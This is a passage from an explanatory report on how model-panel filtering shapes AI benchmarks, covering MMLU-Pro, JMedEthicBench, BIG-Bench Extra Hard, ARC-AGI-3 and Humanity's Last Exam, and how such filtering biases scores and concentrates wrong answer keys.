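Four of the eight models on MMLU-Pro's panel were Llama-2 models, so the panel closely resembled the concentrated one. Li couldn't repeat the vote because the individual votes are not public. But MMLU-Pro contains 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions with their wording unchanged. Li compared models on these questions and on all of MMLU, using the original four options and archived answers, which were available for five of the eight panel models.

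When only the retained questions were counted, the five models that voted lost 1.68 points more (95% interval 1.39 to 1.97) than non-voting systems of similar overall accuracy, as would be expected if the vote penalised its members. Li calculated the same figure for 53,130 groups of five outside systems, and none showed so large an average drop.

The average loss depends heavily on Llama-2-13B, which lost 5.36 points. Without it, the average would be about 0.8. Llama-2-7B lost 2.02 points, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B lost about one each, and Yi-6B gained 1.06. The archived answers are not the ones used in the vote, so a model can gain, and it is not surprising that the average loss is well below the 6.48 points for random panels of eight.

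The evidence is weaker for MMLU-Pro in the form people use, with up to ten options. Li compared scores on the questions from MMLU with scores on the questions from other sources, which had not gone through the vote. Six panel models did 1.57 points worse than comparable systems on the MMLU questions. But about 14% of groups of six systems from outside the panel showed a gap at least as big, so the panel models' gap is not unusual.

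Li also examined whether the retained questions rank models differently. The five panel models and 70 systems not derived from them form 2,775 pairs, and 261 of them switched order. With random subsets that had the same number of questions per subject, only 16 to 39 pairs switched.

Most of the extra changes in ranking were among systems that scored close to random guessing. Of the 70 outside systems, 31 had scored below 40% on all of MMLU. On the retained questions, these 31 scored between 24.2% and 27.3%, and random guessing would give 25%, so the differences between them are mostly luck. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed places, which is within the range for random subsets. Li chose the 30% cut-off after the analysis had run, so this comparison is exploratory.

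A change in the order of two systems counts as an established reversal only if the difference between them is too large to be chance on both the retained questions and the full set, after correcting for the number of pairs. None of the 2,775 pairs met this standard. Li then added 79 systems that descend from the panel models, and 36 established reversals appeared. In every one, the system that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B.

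Greater difficulty alone could change the order of weak models. To control for this, Li built more random subsets that matched the retained questions in subject, estimated difficulty and the letter of the correct option. Li compared 770 pairs of models, each with one descendant of Llama-2-7B and one outside system. The retained questions reversed the order of 315 pairs, while the matched subsets reversed 34 to 44.

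Estimated difficulty therefore doesn't explain what happened to the Llama-2 descendants. The panel is the obvious explanation, but Li doesn't conclude that it was the cause, because the matched subsets were still slightly easier than the retained questions and the later expert review also removed questions. The release doesn't include a record of which step removed each question.

These findings are mainly a problem for comparisons of weak models. GPT-4o already scored far above chance in 2024, and Li found no sign that the retained questions unfairly change the ranking of the stronger systems in the archive.

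### JMedEthicBench: a filter that could help its panel

If a filter keeps the questions that its panel members handle well, a model's vote can raise its own score. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues built a Japanese test of whether models keep to medical ethics when a user presses them over several turns. To find questions that a model ought to refuse, they gave 3,350 candidates to five models and kept the 1,935 that at least two refused to answer. Because refusals are what keep a question in the set, a member's own vote can't lower its refusal rate on the kept questions, by the same algebra as before.

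Liu and colleagues checked whether the models on their panel had gained an advantage in the evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both voted and was evaluated, had an average safety score of 9.06 out of 10. This was below the 9.36 of Claude Opus 4.1, which is from the same family but did not vote. They also compared 15 models from the five panel families with three models from other families (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2).

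| Models | Average safety score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude | 8.81 |
| GPT | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 5.62 |
| Three models from outside families | 6.17 |

Only two of the five families with a model on the panel scored well above the families without one, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT models scored high because they are safer, not because models from the same families were on the panel.

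That may be right, but the test is too weak to settle it. Opus 4.1 may be the safer model, in which case Sonnet 4 could have gained from its vote and still come second. The panel families averaged about 1.1 points more than the outsiders (95% interval 0.03 to 2.11). With only three outsiders, an advantage of about a point could easily go undetected. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and say they can't rule out some remaining effect.

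The panel also voted on single questions, while the final scores come from whole conversations based on those questions, so the algebra doesn't guarantee an advantage in those scores. A more direct test would check whether Sonnet 4's lead over the outsiders is larger on conversations based on the kept questions than on conversations based on all 3,350.

### What builders should disclose, and which remedies researchers have tested

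Readers can check for these effects only if the builder publishes the details of the vote. Li recommends that a release list the panel's members and their lines, the panel's size, the voting rule, the treatment of ties, and each member's result on every question. Anyone who compares models on the benchmark should say whether any of them, or a related model, was on the panel, and report those models separately. They should also say whether the scores come from the same answers used in the vote, because the direction of the penalty is known in advance only if they do.

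Wang and colleagues meet part of this standard, since they name all eight models and state the rule exactly. Without the votes, however, Li couldn't separate the effect of the panel from that of the review. For BigCodeBench, the results for each task are public, but the panel includes every model on the leaderboard, so it changes whenever a model is added. The builders also proposed updating the hard tasks from time to time to keep them difficult. Each version would then need its own list of voting models so that readers could tell which ones had helped to choose the tasks.

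Li's experiments cover two remedies. A larger panel shrinks the part of the penalty that comes from a model's own vote, but not the part that comes from related models' votes. Spreading the seats over more lines removes the 0.66-point disadvantage of a dominant line, while the lines that gained seats lost at most 0.26 points on average. Li did not test whether a spread panel ranks models more accurately.

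A third remedy is to choose the questions using one group of models' answers and score only the other models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this with archived answers to five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. They divided the people and organisations that had released the models into two halves. They used answers from one half's models to choose the questions and scored the other half's models, then swapped the halves, so no model influenced the questions used to score it.

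Zheng and Yang chose the half of the questions that least favoured any one model family, such as Llama or Qwen, over other models of equal ability. They wanted to know whether closely ranked models would stay in the same order on those questions, not to find hard ones.

On the full MMLU-Pro test, 308 pairs of models from different families scored within one point of each other, and 47.1% of these pairs switched order on the chosen questions. Random subsets of the same length, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty, reversed only 18.5%. For these pairs, the order on the full test therefore predicted the order on the chosen questions only slightly better than chance. The overall ranking hardly changed, and no family gained on every benchmark.

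MMLU-Pro's panel is probably not the main cause of this instability. On the original MMLU, which no panel had filtered, 40.7% of close pairs changed places, compared with 16.3% under random subsets. On WinoGrande, which its builders had filtered against RoBERTa, the chosen questions reversed no more pairs than random ones did. On filtered and unfiltered tests alike, a lead of less than one point over a model from another family is weak evidence that a model is better.

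Zheng and Yang don't claim that their chosen questions measure ability better than the full test. Splitting the owners into halves also doesn't fully separate the models, because different owners often release descendants of the same model. A Llama descendant in one half may be tested on questions that other Llama descendants helped to choose, and Li points out that it is still unknown whether this preserves part of the penalty.

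## Raising difficulty until models fail, or checking that people succeed: BIG-Bench Extra Hard and ARC-AGI-3

MMLU-Pro's vote could only filter existing questions. If models can solve nearly all of them, too few remain, and the builder has to make harder ones. Kazemi and colleagues, a mostly Google team, did this for BIG-Bench Extra Hard in February 2025 by changing whole tasks until two reference models did badly on them. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI competitions, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The foundation included a game only if members of the public could finish it.

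### Rebuilding 23 tasks against two Gemini models

BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that needs similar skills. One old task asked simple questions about a small, clean table of penguins. Its replacement gives the model a large table that a faulty program has damaged, describes the fault, and asks for a calculation on the repaired data. Each task has 200 questions, except one with 120. The new questions average about six times the length of the old ones.

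The reference models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and an experimental "Thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reasons at length before it answers. Kazemi and colleagues picked them partly for speed, because they had to rerun both models after every change. If a task was still too easy, they added another kind of difficulty or replaced the task, until both models scored below 70%. They call this method semi-adversarial.

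The threshold applied to a task's average score, so nobody deleted individual questions because a model had answered them correctly. The loop therefore didn't concentrate wrong answer keys within a task the way an item filter does. But a task with many wrong keys easily falls below the threshold. If 30% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves every question scores about 70%, and one more mismatch puts the task under the threshold. The risk is small for tasks about logic, arithmetic or sorting, where a program can compute the right answer, and larger where the key records somebody's judgement.

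### The Boolean-expression task

In most cases the builders looked only at the reference models' scores, but for one task they had to look at how a model was getting its answers. The old version asked for the truth value of short expressions such as "(not True) or False". They made the expressions much longer, but the reference model's accuracy stayed high however many clauses they added. The model was treating each expression as a line of Python, a programming language that evaluates such expressions directly, so the extra length didn't make the task harder.

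The builders then replaced some of the True and False operands with statements that have the same truth value. For example, "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" replaces True, and "24 − 2 is greater than 48 / 2" replaces False. Python can't evaluate the sentence about Ottawa. Most of the models they later tested scored close to the 20% that random guessing would give, though DeepSeek R1 reached 55.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini 67.0%. A model can still use the shortcut if it first works out whether each sentence is true and then runs the code.

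Kazemi and colleagues use this task to illustrate a weakness of their method. If their reference model had not used Python, they might have stopped making the task harder once the expressions were long, and it would have been too easy for any model that used Python.

### Two averages for the same results

At release, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% or 23.9%, depending on the average, and the best reasoning model scored 44.8% or 54.2%. The higher figures are plain averages over all questions. The lower ones, which the builders prefer, are harmonic means over the 23 tasks. If aᵢ is the percentage score on task i, the harmonic mean is

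H = 23 / Σ 1/(aᵢ + 1)

The added 1 prevents division by zero when a model fails a whole task. Because the scores are in the denominator, the lowest ones affect the harmonic mean most. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.5% on a task about scheduling meetings and 59.5% on one about recommending films. Raising its scheduling score by 9.5 points, to 10%, would lift its harmonic mean from 9.8% to about 13%, while adding 9.5 points to its film score would leave the harmonic mean at 9.8%. Either change would raise the plain average by 0.4 points.

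| Model | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini (high reasoning setting) | 44.8% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reference model) | 20.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.8% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.8% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 22.3% |
| Random guessing | 2.4% | 8.4% |

The builders want a general reasoner to be competent at everything. The harmonic mean rewards that, but it also makes the ranking depend on a few very low task scores. DeepSeek R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by 11 points on the plain average but lost on the harmonic mean, largely because it scored zero on two tasks. It also scored below chance on four. When the builders checked such cases, they found that the models had mostly run out of usable output length and broken down before answering, so the harmonic mean partly penalizes a limit on length.

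Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best general-purpose model on both averages, though it led GPT-4o by only 1.6 points on the plain average. Among the reasoning models, its Thinking version came second to o3-mini, even though the builders had made the tasks harder until it failed. It might still have scored higher on tasks built against another company's model. Kazemi and colleagues warn that a fair comparison between the two reference models and others may not be possible, but they expect the problem to disappear as newer versions replace those two.

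### The commonsense tasks and the missing human baseline

BIG-Bench Extra Hard reports a baseline for random guessing but none for people. Its builders wrote or adapted the questions themselves, and the reported scores don't measure how often a careful reader would agree with the answer keys.

In *BIG-bench Extra Hard Commonsense Tasks*, Ernest Davis examined examples from three tasks that the benchmark's builders describe as needing common sense. One task asks what the pronouns in a short text refer to. Davis judged the first five questions in its file to be flawed. In one, an undergraduate and a scientist visit "the lab that needed an assistant", and "he" gets the job. According to the answer key, the scientist needed an assistant, but Davis points out that in the sentence the lab needs one.

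In another task, the model must pick the funniest of ten captions for a *New Yorker* cartoon. Davis chose the listed answer for one cartoon out of five and called the question largely a matter of taste. In the third task, the model must identify which of three online replies are sarcastic, and an answer counts as correct only if all three judgements are right. Davis objects that the grouping adds nothing, because the score is roughly the cube of the accuracy on single replies. A model that judges 88% of replies correctly would score about 68% on groups of three, so grouping can bring a task below the 70% threshold without making any of the judgements harder.

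Davis checked 12 of the 520 questions in these tasks, too few to estimate a fault rate, and the verdicts are one reader's. On the sarcasm task, o3-mini scored 24.0% and GPT-4o 38.5%, and GPT-4o also led on the cartoons. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have made little progress on softer skills such as humour. Davis's verdicts suggest another explanation, since unreliable answer keys would also lower a better reasoner's score. If several people had answered these questions independently, their agreement with the keys would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

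### ARC-AGI-3: games that people must be able to finish

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols and rely on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The program detects a win, so there is no written answer key.

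The Foundation tested candidate games three days a week at a centre in San Francisco. The participants were members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. In a 90-minute session, each person tried about nine games they had never seen before, with one attempt at each. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game, and the attempt ended after 30. Participants received $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them independently finished every level. Otherwise it went back to its developer, who could watch recordings of where people got stuck.

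In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and 135 games made it into the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a fee of about $13 per attempt before bonuses, which comes to roughly $37,000 in total. It also reports that one model's best run under standard conditions cost $26,098, so testing people was not much more expensive than testing a model once.

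The builders also had to prevent wins by luck. In an earlier preview, ARC Prize found that brute force could beat some games without any reasoning. In the final version, a player making random moves should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though the limit is looser for the opening level, which is a tutorial. This limit serves the same purpose as a low guessing floor in a multiple-choice test.

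### What "100% solvable" means

The Foundation announced that people can solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems score below 1%. The two figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games succeeded, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried the hardest did. The private games, which decide the official scores, are harder for both people and models.

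Two successes out of ten is also a lenient standard. If only one person in ten could finish a game, a group of ten would still include at least two successes about 26% of the time. Many people also seem to have given up, since half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. The Foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, and it did not count attempts of 30 actions or fewer. Both choices would tend to raise the completion rate.

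The models' score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level a model completes, the score is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number among people who completed that level. A cap allows a little extra credit for beating the median. A level that the model doesn't finish counts as zero, and later levels carry more weight. If people needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, it would earn 1%. In practice the Foundation stops a model after five times the human median, so a model that completed every level just before the cutoff would score 4%.

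A score below 1% therefore doesn't mean a model completed fewer than 1% of the levels. A typical person would also score well below 100%, because most people leave some games unfinished. Even so, the gap between people and models was very large in March 2026. Given the same short prompt and no tools, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% on the semi-private games, which the Foundation keeps for testing commercial models.

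### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in the official test setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI's engineers thought this was too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing two general settings. One retained the model's earlier reasoning between moves, and the other compressed long histories to fit in its memory. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out software that contains knowledge of the test.

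ARC Prize now reports results under two setups. In the *Standard harness*, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The *Provider Adapter* also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the provider's tools for managing long conversations. The figures below for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, come from ARC Prize, and those for later models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

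| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The listed models score within 2.5 points of each other with the adapter, but under standard conditions they are still far apart and none is close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* relied on the adapter result, 99.9%, when it announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Comparing that result with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would exaggerate the improvement, because the setup changed along with the model. In the official setup, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

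The setup can matter more than how long the model reasons. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best result in the standard setup. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it treats every company's models alike, and because its staff believe a truly general AI should manage without help. The standard setup makes sense for comparing companies, but the adapter may be fairer for comparing models with people, since the people in San Francisco could remember what they had tried and why.

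Developers can also build larger systems around a model. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, which is a result for the model and system together. Faisal reports that the winning team in the Foundation's own competition, where entries run offline, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Its designer had prepared it specially for these games, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than the official scores are.

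### What a human solve guarantees

When a person finishes a game, they prove that a solution exists and that a player can find it from what the game shows, so a model that fails the same game has failed at something possible. Requiring models to score below 70% doesn't show that a task can be solved. The earlier octahedron question, whose answer key is wrong, would even help its task get under that threshold. Requiring two people to succeed would exclude the question, unless both made the same mistake as the key.

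Scoring can be unfair even when people can complete the game. ARC Prize found that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to reach, however well the person played afterwards. The original baseline was the second-best player, so luck could decide the score. ARC Prize therefore changed the baseline to the median player.

Checking that people can solve a test doesn't keep it hard for models either. ARC-AGI-3 contains only games that some untrained people can learn within half an hour, so a model that learns such games as well as they do will pass. Its builders expected models to need far more actions than people, even in games the models won. But GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, was also tested on more than 400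 people, and its winning competition score still rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

Some of that rise may have come from practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that recent models' training data covered ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 densely, whether or not the developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the benchmark's colour code correctly even though the prompt didn't include it. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so memorised solutions are less useful. Developers can still generate many new games for training, and a high score alone doesn't show whether they did.

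BIG-Bench Extra Hard was less protected from the start because its threshold applied only to the two models used to set its difficulty. At release, o3-mini already scored above 70% on five of the 23 tasks. Its overall score of 44.8% dates from February 2025 and doesn't indicate how current models would score.

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If few people can complete these tasks in half an hour, testing them on ten members of the public will no longer be enough to show that the tasks are solvable.

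## Humanity's Last Exam: questions that stumped several frontier models

Humanity's Last Exam contains questions that usually only a specialist can check, whereas anyone can check that an ARC-AGI-3 game is winnable by playing it. One question gives a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone and asks for a translation. Another asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

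The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the exam with Scale AI, which produces data for training and testing models. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the idea came from a conversation between Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, and Elon Musk. Musk thought MMLU's questions were at undergraduate level and wanted problems for a world-class expert. The public call for questions opened in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About three quarters of the questions need an exact answer, such as a number or a short phrase, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options.

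### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The numbers below come from Phan and colleagues, their leaderboard page, and the *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Attempts at the model check | over 70,000 |
| Questions that passed it | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after the first round of review | 6,000 |
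| Public questions at launch | 2,700 |
| Public questions since April 2025 | 2,500 |

Contributors submitted each question with an answer key, a written solution, and their name and institution. The reference models then tried to answer it, and GPT-4o compared each response with the key. Questions with an image went to four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. Versions of o1 thus made up half of the panel for text-only questions, much as Llama-2 models made up half of MMLU-Pro's panel.

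An exact-answer question passed the filter only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right, because a single correct answer might be a lucky guess. Phan and colleagues also state the multiple-choice rule differently, requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions can give different results. On a five-option question, random guessing is right 20% of the time. One correct answer among six models is 17%, which satisfies both versions, but one among four is 25%, which satisfies only the first.

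About 19% of the attempts passed. Some attempts were presumably reworked versions of earlier ones, because Phan and colleagues encouraged writers to change a question, for example by adding more options, if a model had reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The pass rate therefore doesn't mean that models could solve 81% of the distinct questions.

Reworking a question also gives it more chances to pass by luck. Suppose each of four models has an even chance of solving an exact-answer question. All four will fail it only 6% of the time. If the writer submits ten equally hard versions, the chance that at least one stumps all four is 48%.

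### Why multiple-choice questions had an easier rule

When four models guess independently on a five-option question, as in the earlier example, at least one of them is right 59% of the time. A rule that all four must fail would therefore keep only 41% of such questions. The all-but-one rule also keeps the questions that a single model gets right:

exactly one right: 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 41%

This brings the share it keeps to 82%. For text-only questions with six models, the two rules would keep 26% and 66%. So even the easier rule would discard about a third of the five-option text questions on which all six models are only guessing. The real shares are probably different, because related models tend to pick the same wrong option.

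The easier rule also lets in questions that one of the models can reliably answer. A multiple-choice question passes if o1 solves it every time and the other models always fail. With a single check, this looks the same as a lucky guess. Reviewers could still mark the question down later, since the second-round review guidelines call for a "borderline" rating when one or more models answered a challenging question correctly.

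### Why filtered models still score above zero

GPT-4o can score above zero on the exact-answer questions even though each one had to stump it. A language model's output is partly random, so a model can fail a question during the check and solve it the next day. This variation between runs is called *sampling noise*.

Suppose a model is tested on a pool of 100 questions. It never solves 50 of them and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others, so it would score about 25%. The builder runs the model once and drops the roughly 25 questions it gets right. The model still has a 50% chance on 25 of the remaining 75, so on the next run it would get about 12 or 13 right, a score of about 17%.

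More runs bring the score down quickly:

| Runs the model must fail | Never solved | Solved half the time | Score on the next run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 25% |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 17% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 10% |
| 4 | 50 | 3.1 | 3% |

In general, let pᵢ be the chance that the model solves question i in one run, and let k be the number of runs it must fail. The expected score on the questions that remain is then approximately

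S = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ / Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

This is zero only if the model solves every question either always or never.

Four different models can have the same effect as four runs of one model, but only if they all have some chance of answering the same questions correctly. If the other three could never solve the 50 uncertain questions, they would remove none of them, and the first model would still score 17%. The all-but-one rule weakens the filter further for multiple-choice questions.

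Builders can reduce sampling noise by lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Phan and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could when they scored the models. OpenAI's o1 allowed only a temperature of 1, so its answers could vary more between runs.

They could also have repeated the check and removed more of these questions, but they decided against filtering so strictly. Apart from cost, a good reason not to is that repeated filtering can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 10 of the 50 questions the model never solves have a wrong key. Like the octahedron question, they survive every run, so they rise from 10% of the original pool to 13% of what is left after one run and 19% after four.

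Sampling noise is only one reason for scores above zero. Contributors revised their questions after the check, and according to the reviewers' instructions, models often get a question right once its mathematical notation is properly formatted or text replaces an image. Submissions opened in September 2024, but Phan and colleagues scored a November version of GPT-4o and a December version of o1, so some questions may have been checked against earlier versions. A different grader, o3-mini, marked the final answers.

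### Prizes and the five-minute rule

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. These incentives attracted experts, but they also rewarded them for writing questions that models were marked wrong on, which happens easily when the answer key is wrong. Attaching the writers' names and institutions probably discouraged deliberate tricks, but it couldn't do much about mistakes they didn't notice.

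"Questions which merely stump models are not necessarily high quality," Phan and colleagues write in their instructions for the review, so the organisers followed the filter with two rounds of human review. They recruited reviewers with graduate degrees through Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI. In the first round, one to three reviews of each question came from people in its field, who scored it from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and the best first-round reviewers examined the questions and the earlier feedback, and the organisers gave final approval.

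The reviewers mainly judged whether a question was original, precise, difficult enough and in the right format. They also had to confirm that the models had answered incorrectly, because the automatic grader sometimes rejected an answer that matched the key. In the first round, a question below graduate level could be acceptable if the models failed it. The second-round guidelines were stricter and had a separate low rating for easy questions that models got wrong. The same rating applied to questions that were hard only because they needed a long calculation, since the models had no calculator.

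Checking the answer was a smaller part of the reviewers' job. They were supposed to judge whether it was plausible, but did not have to verify it further if they lacked the background or if working out the solution would take more than five minutes. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes on average, and an expert will often need longer than that to solve a question that o1 gets wrong.

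Answering a question without seeing the key can reveal an ambiguity that a reviewer might miss. On the earlier chessboard question, a reviewer who sees the key, 204, next to a worked solution will probably accept it, but someone answering without the key may well write 64.

Getting an independent answer to every question would have taken a lot of expert time, but it may have been feasible. Reviewing 13,000 questions one to three times each, at three to five minutes per review, takes between 650 and 3,250 hours. If an expert needed an hour per question, answering each of the final 2,500 questions once would take 2,500 hours. Finding the experts may have been the bigger problem. The exam covers more than a hundred subjects, and some questions draw on the contributor's own unpublished research, so few other people may be able to answer them. In separate audits, people did solve a few hundred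 questions in full.

Phan and colleagues write that the low scores show a significant gap between models and human experts, but they tested only the models and report no expert baseline. Each question's writer can presumably answer it. How well another specialist in the same field would do is unknown, and nobody would do well on the whole exam.

After launch, the organisers paid outsiders to report errors, and they removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. They looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, then checked each by hand. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve pool. The final set of 2,500 questions, completed in April 2025, produced about the same scores as before.

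### Scores at release

| Model | Had it helped to filter the questions? | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text-only questions) | no | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are "not strongly indicative of progress", and guessing helps explain why. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam and have five or more options each, so a model that guessed on all of them and failed everything else would score somewhat under 4.8% on average. Four of the eight models scored below 4.8%, and a new model could gain a point or two just by guessing on questions where an older one had confidently chosen the wrong option.

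The reference models are probably at a disadvantage, like the panel members that Li studied, and this may explain part of o3-mini's lead over o1.

The results by subject don't settle how large that part is. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics against 7.4% for o1, and was also far ahead in physics. o1 led in the humanities, by 8.8% to 5.2%, and slightly in chemistry. An equal penalty in every subject would not produce this pattern, so o3-mini probably was better at mathematics. But the filter removes the most questions in a reference model's strongest subject, and if that was mathematics for o1, its penalty would also have been largest there.

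Each model also gives a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer. *Calibration error* measures the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and it ranged from 73 to 89 percentage points when the exam was released. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise when a question exceeds their abilities.

The filter exaggerates overconfidence in the models used for filtering. Suppose a model is 80% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. The filter keeps only the 20 questions it got wrong. If the model gives the same answers again, it will be 80% confident and never correct. Grok 2 wasn't used in the filter but still had a calibration error of 87 points, so overconfidence was probably a real problem too.

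### Current scores

In early 2025, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on the exam by the end of that year. The highest score in the *Nature* version, from January 2026, was 25.3%, for GPT-5. Several models have since passed 50%.

The top entry on the organisers' leaderboard scores 54.8%, plus or minus about 1.9 points, and the next scores 46.5%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8%, according to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on Anthropic's model card.

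Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with web search and the ability to run code. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, used another model to check the records for answers copied from such sources, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. Tools change what the exam measures, since the organisers had removed questions that were easy to look up with the search tools of early 2025. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that other leaderboards often leave out tools or mix scores on the full exam with those on its text-only part. This is one reason published records conflict.

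Refusals also make scores harder to compare. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 declined 9% of the questions and scored 53%. If every refusal counted as wrong, its selective accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the questions it answered, was about 58%. Some tests, including the one behind Artificial Analysis's 55.5% result, let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer when Fable 5 refused, so their scores reflect both models.

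Current models may be able to score higher than this. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked new models on HLE-Diamond, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The organisers have also released HLE-Rolling, an updated version that replaces some of the easy questions with harder ones. Scores on either test cannot be compared with scores on the original 2,500 questions.

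The rise from single digits to about 55% reflects real progress, but it looks steeper because the filter pushed the first scores close to zero. Some later gains may also come from memorisation, because the questions and answers have been public since early 2025. The organisers kept a private set of questions to detect this, but their leaderboard doesn't include scores on that set.

The newer scores are also evidence about whether the answer keys are correct. When a model that has not seen the answer reaches the same one as the question's writer, the key is probably correct. Questions that every strong model still fails lack this evidence, and they probably include a disproportionate share of the keys that experts dispute. The organisers put the disputed keys at 15.4% of the public set.

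## What audits of Humanity's Last Exam found

Filtering can turn a low error rate among submitted questions into a high one on the finished test, so a disputed share of 15.4% doesn't mean that the question writers were unusually careless.

### How a filter concentrates wrong keys

Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions and 5% of them have a wrong answer key. One model attempts them all, and the filter removes every question where the model's answer matches the key. If the model matches a wrong key 3% of the time, the filter keeps 485 of the 500 faulty questions. The number of sound questions it keeps depends on how good the model is.

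| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 485 | 9% |
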